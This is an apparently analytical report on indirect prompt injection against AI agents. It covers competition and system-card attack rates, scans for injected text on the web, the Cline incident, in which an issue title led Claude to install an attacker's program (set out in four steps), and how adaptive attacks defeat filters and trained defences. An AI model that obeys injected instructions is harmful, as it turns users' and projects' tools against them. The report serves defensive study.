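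These rates leave out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but its answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer also met the other criteria in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5 per cent. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of the harmful actions came with an answer that passed. Counting every harmful action, hidden or not, would therefore roughly double the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and quadruple the one for Opus 4.5. Some users would have noticed the attacks that weren't hidden, though possibly too late to act.

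| Kind of agent | Attack success rate per attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68 to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96 to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41 to 2.62% |

The intervals are narrow because there were many attempts, but they don't account for the choice of scenarios. A different set of eight computer-use scenarios could easily give a different rate. Three models couldn't read images and were excluded from those scenarios, so the rows also cover different sets of models.

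Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents resisted attacks better because the coding scenarios came from real sessions, which may resemble the data in the models' safety training. They also write that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in tool use, but in their own figures, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use (16.2 per cent) than in tool use (8.9 per cent).

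A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and with so few models this could be chance. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the most resistant.

### Attacks that work on other models

Gray Swan's researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits Hofer and colleagues' finding that attacks developed on a weak model transfer poorly to a strong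 one.

An attack that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. The low success rates per attempt therefore mostly measure how hard it is to find an attack text that works, as in the email challenge with 839 participants.

One attack template, which presented the conversation as a simulation and gave the agent a fake control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it.

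Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, faked reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion would predict this. But most of the models in the competition had their own reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason before they act.

### How far the results are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. A real attacker rarely sees the user's conversation or knows the identifier of the email he wants hidden, and would have to find these out first. The organizers had also asked the vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect the models.

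The bound applies only when the attacker and the agent each get one turn. An attacker who could respond to the agent's reply, or plant one text that leads the agent to another, might succeed more often.

The term "upper bound" fits how much the attackers knew better than how skilled they were. The rates are averages over all entrants, including beginners, and a few entrants produced a large share of the successes, so an expert with the same view of the conversation should beat the average.

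Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, could reuse on one model what had worked on another, and might submit hundreds of variants of a favourite trick. This is less of a problem for comparing models, because the website hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and the number of people attacking a model had no clear relation to how often attacks on it succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants didn't know which models were Anthropic's.

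Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the end. If participants had been running out of attacks that worked, the rise would have slowed.

### Anthropic's figures from February to July 2026

The competition's models date from 2025. The most detailed figures for newer models come from system cards, the testing and safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic reports separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, usually with and without the extra safeguards in its products.

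Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an attack success rate of zero for coding, even with 200 attempts at each goal. Two of its tests use Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that learns from its failures.

For computer use, Opus 4.6 also had an attack success rate of zero when it reasoned at length before acting, a setting Anthropic calls extended thinking. Opus 4.5 had done the same, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against this attacker, a single attempt on the same Opus 4.6 model succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 200 attempts achieved 78.6 per cent of the attacker's goals. Safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7 and 57.1 per cent.

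The browser results for Opus 4.6 also jumped. In February, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario succeeded in 2.06 per cent of 389 scenarios when the model had no safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's later results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports success rates against Opus 4.6 of 80.41 per cent without safeguards and 7.43 per cent with them. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. The change from 389 scenarios to 148 shows that the later test was different, and it was presumably much harder. In computer-use tests, single attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time.

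So a change in the percentages from one card to the next doesn't show that models got better or worse. Comparisons within a card are safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives these results for four models with extended thinking. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) |
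|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 | 7.14%; 7 | 31.5%; 81 |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards | 2.09%; 15 | 5.11%; 8 | 0.08%; 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 | 2.25%; 4 | 0.93%; 9 |
| Sonnet 5 with safeguards | 0.09%; 5 | 1.46%; 4 | 0%; 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 | 0.82%; 4 | 29.7%; 71 |
| Mythos 5 with safeguards | 0.41%; 11 | 0.46%; 3 | 0%; 0 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.54%; 1 | 3.70%; 11 |
| Opus 5 with safeguards | 0.18%; 4 | 0.25%; 1 | 0%; 0 |

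Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8 in every column. A single attack success rate is not enough to describe a model's resistance. Mythos 5, for example, resisted nearly every attack in the coding and computer-use tests, but attacks succeeded in more than half of the browser scenarios when it had no safeguards.

The three columns also have different attackers. The coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so the coding figures look somewhat better than they would if it had practised against the model being tested. The computer-use attacker practised directly on its test cases, and professional attackers wrote the texts for the browser.

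Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 7.03 per cent in coding, compared with zero for Opus 4.6. The July table leaves out Opus 4.6, so we cannot tell whether the later model was weaker or the attacker had improved.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. Turning it off made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in coding, where 17.44 per cent of attempts succeeded, but less vulnerable in the browser, where 17.8 per cent did. In the competition's follow-up test, 30 per cent of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded when it reasoned first, compared with 35 per cent when it didn't.

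### Zero per cent in the browser

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That result is in the card, but it applies only with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, 3.70 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with extended thinking and 4.30 per cent without it.

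Auto mode is the main reason for the zero result. It also cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. Without auto mode, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models in the browser. The 3.70 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that runs Opus 5 in its own browser agent without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Cowork product always has at least the probes, so the figures without any safeguards don't apply to it.

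Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations users face, the 95 per cent upper limit would be about 2.3 per cent of situations. They aren't a random sample, and the attacker got only ten attempts at each. OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in a 9 September revision, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

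The Decoder's other figure comes from a new Gray Swan benchmark, a follow-up to the competition. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organizers selected because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The card gives the same numbers, and Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards for this benchmark.

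### What repetition adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds in 0.5 per cent of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can practise on their own account.

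The formula overestimates how often attacks succeed against Opus 4.6 on computer use. If each attempt independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. Anthropic reported a figure of 78.6 per cent, even though the attacker learned from failed attempts, which should have raised it.

The likely reason is that 17.8 per cent is an average over very different scenarios. The Opus 5 card reports 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6 per cent is 11 out of 14. (The other 200-attempt figures in the Opus 4.6 table are also multiples of one fourteenth.) It seems the attacker broke 11 scenarios and never broke the other three. If so, the average success rate in those 11 was about 22.7 per cent per attempt, and 200 attempts were far more than the attacker needed there.

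With m scenarios, each with its own success probability pᵢ, the expected share that the attacker breaks in n attempts is

(1/m) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If n is more than one and the pᵢ are not all equal, this is lower than the simple formula gives for their average. If every pᵢ is either zero or one, repeated attempts don't raise the success rate.

The same thing happens in most of the published figures. In this table the fourth column comes from the simple formula.

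| Test, without extra safeguards unless noted | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | About 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new Gray Swan benchmark (public version, perhaps with safeguards) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

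Opus 5's computer-use result is the most lopsided. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, or 0.54 per cent, but all 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average doesn't describe any single scenario.

An older result shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 per cent for ten, close to the reported figure, and 99 per cent for 100, far above it. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and the remaining scenarios are harder. Anthropic and Gray Swan have since corrected grading errors in the earlier benchmark that Anthropic used, so the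 absolute rates may be off.

Users in the resistant scenarios are safer, though 200 failures don't rule out a success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent per attempt. The average understates the danger to users in the vulnerable scenarios. An attacker can rehearse on his own account to find out which situations are vulnerable, then look for victims in them.

Repeating an attack is also harder outside a test than the formula assumes. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points matter less if attackers first practise using their own accounts.

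### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI updated its figures for the GPT-5.6 models on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained, succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time on Sol, the most capable of the three models. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results succeeded more often, with average rates of 3.77 per cent on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna.

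The three models rank in the opposite order on Gray Swan's new benchmark. According to the Opus 5 card, an attacker with 15 attempts has a 20.0 per cent chance of success against Sol, 30.4 per cent against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna, which had the lowest rate in OpenAI's own figures. However, the two tests use different attacks and count different things, and the gaps between OpenAI's figures are small. For Sol, the single-attempt rates on the two tests are close, at 3.77 and 3.1 per cent.

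OpenAI had published less about GPT-5.5. After Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents and found only one score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. The GPT-5.6 rates are more useful, but they may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, whose card OpenAI published in September.

The same comparison includes no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, so the best evidence on Google's models comes from outside the company. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The difference probably exaggerates the improvement, because participants had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro.

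Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its benchmark comparison. Participants attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, among other models, to produce the new benchmark, so its result isn't comparable with the rest. Among the other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with an attack success rate of 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its rivals' models as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards. If anything, that should have favoured the rivals.

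### Which kind of agent does worst?

Across the tests, coding agents are usually among the harder targets per attempt. They had the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition and, in the July results, for three of Anthropic's four models when tested without safeguards. The exception is Opus 5, whose rates for coding and computer use are practically the same.

For Opus 5, coding and computer use rank differently when counting broken scenarios instead of successful attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios but only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. Someone who needs a single working attack on a coding agent therefore has more scenarios in which to find one than the rate per attempt suggests.

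The sources disagree about how vulnerable agents are during computer use and browsing. In the competition, computer-use agents resisted attacks better on average than agents that call tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both more vulnerable when operating a computer. In February, Opus 4.6 was by far the most vulnerable in computer use, while the browser test suggested almost no problem. By July, individual attempts succeeded most often in the browser for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and in computer use for Sonnet 5. Anthropic had changed its browser test in the meantime, so the change in ranking may have little to do with the models.

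None of these tests has a separate category for email and calendar assistants. The competition groups them under tool use, along with shopping and healthcare agents. AgentDojo has an office domain with email, a calendar and files. When Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded less often in that domain than in the other three. They succeeded most often in the chat domain, where about 67 per cent of single-task black-box attacks worked. Plain commands, without any search for better wording, worked about a quarter of the time in the chat domain and almost never in the office domain.

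That ranking is weak evidence about a real mailbox, because AgentDojo's attacker controls one slot in a small set of messages and targets one kind of assistant. The low rates for coding are similarly limited, because they assume that the agent receives a stranger's text as a file or a tool result, while some automated pipelines paste it into the user's message.

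## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far on their own accounts or in simulations. Evidence from outside the laboratory is of three kinds, which news reports often confuse: injected text on a public page, a flaw demonstrated in a product, and an attack that harmed someone. EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw, since Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Injected text on a page shows only that somebody wrote it, since an agent may never have read it.

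Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint had reported attacks "executed against production AI systems in the wild". Both companies found injected text on websites, but neither documented an agent obeying it.

### How much injected text is on the web?

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, four researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, drawn from earlier research and varied with synonyms, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After checking, they kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

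That is about eight pages in every million, and one host in 87,000. A few site owners account for many of the pages. For example, the researchers found 1,463 pages with an instruction to tell a story, all on two hosts.

Site operators wrote 80.6 per cent of the injections in the crawl. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8 per cent (220 injections) came from users, for example in comments. The attacker in Brave's demonstration against Comet, who posted a comment on Reddit, would belong to this last group. However, Common Crawl contains little social media, where most such comments would probably appear.

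For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched the same archive, Common Crawl. Each monthly edition contains two to three billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so the search missed most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google first looked for known prompt-injection phrases, then had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally had people check the results.

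Google repeated the scan on several editions and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. If the counts were small, one site owner adding the same text to many pages could have caused the whole increase.

Much of the injected text is also older than this increase. The academic researchers looked up earlier copies of their 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8 per cent of the pages with a copy from a year before already contained an injection. This doesn't show whether the total was growing, because the researchers started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and so missed pages whose owners had removed theirs earlier.

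### What the authors wanted

Two security companies published individual examples. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described twelve cases. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten that Forcepoint had found by searching live sites for four common phrases.

The table sorts the findings by the apparent aim of the injected text. In the academic study, one injection can have several aims.

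| Aim | Google | Sewani (10 examples) | *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (15,387 injections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks and meaningless output | Many | 1, possibly a test | 8,469 |
| Promotion | Some, including text apparently written by marketing software | 2 | 1,521 |
| Keeping AI readers out, or detecting them | Many | 2 | 4,093 to restrict use; 3,096 to detect |
| Data theft or access to private pages | A few | 2 | 13 |
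| Destruction | Several sites | 1 | 157 |
| Payment fraud | No such category | 2 | No such category |

The total of 15,387 includes 3,312 injections that the academic researchers found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched specifically for injections, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Most of this text seems to come from people who are annoyed or amused by automated readers. The most common template, found on 373 hosts, is a request for the model to produce random numbers. Others contain a ban on using personal information, or a request that an AI reveal itself by including a particular word in a form. One site in Google's scan had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

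Attempts at data theft were rare. The academic study found 13, of which nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Google's example was a site owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

Some of Sewani's examples look less serious than his descriptions suggest. He classifies one hidden text as a denial-of-service attack because it says copyright forbids the AI to answer questions about the page, but the same text then requests a poem about corn. Another requests an API key but also instructs the model not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

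One text is harder to dismiss because it includes a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and steps for confirming the payment. Sewani concludes from this detail that its author meant it for immediate use. But a prankster could write the same thing, and a demand for $5,000 is easy to notice. Unit 42 found the same text on the same site, so the two reports contain fewer separate cases than they seem to.

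Unit 42's best evidence of criminal intent is a page it reported in December 2025. The page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. The page's owner was running an ordinary scam and so had an obvious reason to want the injection to work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed advertisement checker.

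The companies also disagree about how organized this activity is. Sewani takes wording reused across sites as a sign of organized tools. The academic researchers found even more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of injections, but no evidence of coordination. People copying jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

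### Would a model have obeyed?

The academic researchers tested 100 of the injected texts they had found, each from a different page. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

Models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received the page as plain text, compared with 1.1 per cent when they received its source code. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human visitors. Small models followed it most often, in 8 per cent of plain-text runs, while commercial models followed it in five of 800 runs across all formats.

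Source code was less protective than these figures suggest, because it was often too long for a model to handle, and 20.3 per cent of those runs ended in an error. In six runs across the experiment, a model explicitly identified the injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The models had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would have deleted a file or sent money. It does suggest that the typical injection on the web is much weaker than those in the Gray Swan competition.

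### What the searches miss and overcount

All these searches rely at least partly on known phrases, so they find crude injections more easily than careful ones. For example, the email to ChatGPT users that was disguised as a meeting follow-up might not have matched any of the phrases. The academic study can also miss instructions in other languages or inside images. An attacker can evade any crawler by sending the malicious version of a page only to certain agents.

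None of the searches covered private messages either. Emails and calendar invitations don't appear in a public web archive. Nor do internal company documents.

Overcounting is also a problem. The academic researchers counted every match in an HTTP header as an injection without reviewing it individually. HTTP headers are technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. They contained 7,887 of the 15,387 injections, mostly in fields that site owners had invented for AI readers. Few people would write such a field by accident, so most are probably real instructions. But only one of the four page formats in the experiment included headers, and headers can't influence an agent that never receives them.

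The main risk for Google and Forcepoint is counting a joke or an experiment as an attack, because a command to delete every file looks the same whatever its author intended. Unit 42 classifies 14.2 per cent of the intents in its data as destructive, while commands make up about 1 per cent of the academic study's cases. The companies' customers may come across more dangerous pages, or the two groups may classify text differently. Unit 42's percentages can't be converted into a rate for the web because its report, like Google's, doesn't estimate prevalence.

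### The Cline incident

In February 2026, an attacker published a tampered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacker probably gained publishing access through an instruction injected into a GitHub issue.

Cline had added an AI agent to its GitHub project on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, it could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered how an attacker could use this to take over Cline's releases. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes the attack:

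1. The attacker opens an issue. Cline's workflow inserts the title into Claude's prompt. The title mentions a tool error and tells Claude to install a helper program before continuing.
2. Claude installs it. The program comes from the attacker's copy of the project and includes a script that runs during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
3. The script can't reach the tokens for publishing Cline, because this workflow doesn't have them. It does share a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version. The script fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the older files, and then puts malicious files in their place.
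4. That night, the publishing workflow loads the malicious files. They run with access to the publishing tokens, which also work for Cline's regular releases.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the injected instructions every time. The same model had resisted attacks best in the Gray Swan competition. It probably failed here because Cline's workflow put the stranger's text in the user's message and because installing a program is a normal step in a coding task.

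Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. He says he tried three more times to reach the company, without getting a substantive reply, before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour after publication and later called its response time "unacceptable".

By then somebody had already tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attempt from archived GitHub data with the help of an AI tool. On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation opened an issue on the real Cline project. The issue's title contained an instruction very similar to Khan's. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Bargury thinks the attacker had found Khan's test project, which was public at the time. Khan noticed suspicious failures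 in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line tool.

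On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of that tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and then revoked the right token.

### What is disputed about the incident

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. Bargury is highly confident that it came from the issue of 28 January. Khan calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also describes the method of theft as unconfirmed. The archived data shows the issue being opened but does not show the theft. Injection is still the best available explanation, because the injected issue, the later failures and the use of a publishing token fit together well.

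The attacker's identity and motive are also unclear (The Hacker News, 2026). Bargury found that the same account had tested a different flaw in a project that another company, New Relic, had set up for people who look for security bugs. He concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. That would explain why the release contained no malware, but not why the attacker waited three weeks and then installed software on strangers' machines.

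People disagree about the harm as well. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and its editor extensions were never affected. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But OpenClaw is an agent that can be given broad access to a computer, and the users hadn't chosen to install it.

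LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. One developer or automated system can download a package several times, so the number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 in the title.

Cline was a real victim, since an outsider published software under its name. Its users were victims too, although the known damage to them was small. In 2022, attackers also embarrassed a real company, Remoteli.io, through its Twitter bot, but they did so by writing to the bot directly.

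### Reports of criminal tools

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This trade press claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, it matters because the tools would let people without much skill attempt such attacks. It would not show that anyone had used one successfully, and criminals also advertise tools that don't work.

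Something similar had already happened with Cline. Khan had published a tool that automates the attack on GitHub's cache, and the failed nightly runs showed signs of the tool. The attacker may therefore have needed to write little more than the issue's title.

### Why are there so few known victims?

The number of known victims depends on three things:

known victims = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices and makes public

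A low number could therefore mean that the attack rarely works or isn't worth trying. It could also mean that attackers have only recently had good targets, or that most victims never find out.

The attempts themselves support the first explanation. Researchers had publicly described data theft by injection since 2023, yet the scans found mostly pranks and crude commands. Google suggests that attackers considered these attacks exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Criminals also have easier options, such as ordinary phishing by calendar invitation, which doesn't require an AI assistant.

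Unit 42 likewise saw a gap between the severe attacks in demonstrations and the limited manipulation that earlier reports had found in practice. Demonstrations often assume that the agent will read the right page, have the right permissions and act without asking for approval, but an attacker needs all three at once.

The second explanation is that targets worth attacking are new. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more capable and attackers can use AI to automate their work. If Google is right, the small number of past victims is a poor predictor of how many there will be in the next few years.

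Takeovers are also hard to notice, and one like ShadowLeak might leave no record on the user's side. A user who later discovers that someone has stolen her password has little reason to suspect an email that her assistant summarized weeks before. Unit 42 rates attacks by the attackers' intent, partly because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed.

The Cline incident fits both explanations. The attacker needed a badly configured workflow, a shared cache and a token that the company had failed to revoke, all at the same time. But the injected issue was open for only about five minutes, and Cline didn't stop the release even after Khan had warned it about the flaw and the credentials. If the attacker had stolen the token and never used it, the theft might have gone unreported.

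The scans support the first explanation fairly well for untargeted attacks on the open web, but they provide much less evidence about targeted attacks, such as an email to a chosen employee. The best evidence on targeted attacks would be the logs of companies that run agents. OpenAI's report that most known attempts on ChatGPT fail helps somewhat, but it may not cover the best-disguised attempts.

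## Can defences remove the threat, or only limit what a takeover can do?

Too few attacks are known to judge defences by how well they work in real use, so the evidence comes from tests and from arguments about how agents work. In the email example, the attack succeeds only if the stranger's text reaches the model, the model obeys it, and the assistant has a tool that can send the bank statement out. Developers can filter the text, train the model not to obey it, and limit the tools or require confirmation before the assistant uses them. They can also change the loop so that the model chooses its actions before it reads anything a stranger wrote.

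### Training

Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain injected text, and rewards them for recognizing it and refusing to comply. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find injections that work against its browser agent. According to the technology site ITPro, the attacker learns from its successes and failures, and OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that the agent fails to resist. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one of these attacks, an email planted in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed the email's instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's CEO.

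Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. When Anthropic's browser extension had no other safeguards, attacks on it succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0 per cent with the newer Opus 4.5. The attacker was a program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. An attacker can still succeed by finding wording that the training didn't cover.

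### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads outside content before the agent does and flags likely injections. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. The email about a restructuring, for example, mentioned a compliance system. Such systems exist, and a filter that sees only the email can't tell whether this company has one.

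David C has a simpler objection to filters that block known phrases, which is that an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

Filters can still help a lot, as Anthropic's test of its browser extension shows. The first set of safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4 per cent. With the improved set, the rate against the older Sonnet 4.5 was 1.9 per cent, so the safeguards made more difference than the change of model. They consist of classifiers that scan untrusted content and an intervention that adjusts the model's behaviour when the classifiers flag something. However, the attacker used known techniques, which are the easiest for a classifier to learn.

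### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who revised their texts to get past each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

The automated attacks all used the same kind of loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. These are the results for the other ten:

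| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted from outside text with special markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
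| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on the same benchmark. So a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how well a defence will hold up once attackers know about it.

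Readers can't use the table to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. Their attackers also had a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence scores. An attacker who emails a stranger usually has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

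In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent of them. It is therefore risky to call a defence secure just because a program failed to break it.

All 12 defences try to influence or check how a model interprets the text. None of them takes away tools or sets the agent's actions in advance, so the results aren't evidence against defences that do.

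### Asking the user first

A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action the model has selected. It works only if it shows what will happen and why, and the user has time to read it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problems of defending several kinds of agent. A user can easily review a draft email on a desktop computer, but this is much harder when the assistant reads it out over a phone or smartwatch. A draft can also contain private data in invisible characters, which even a careful user would miss. If a developer skips confirmation for emails to colleagues because nothing leaves the company, an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

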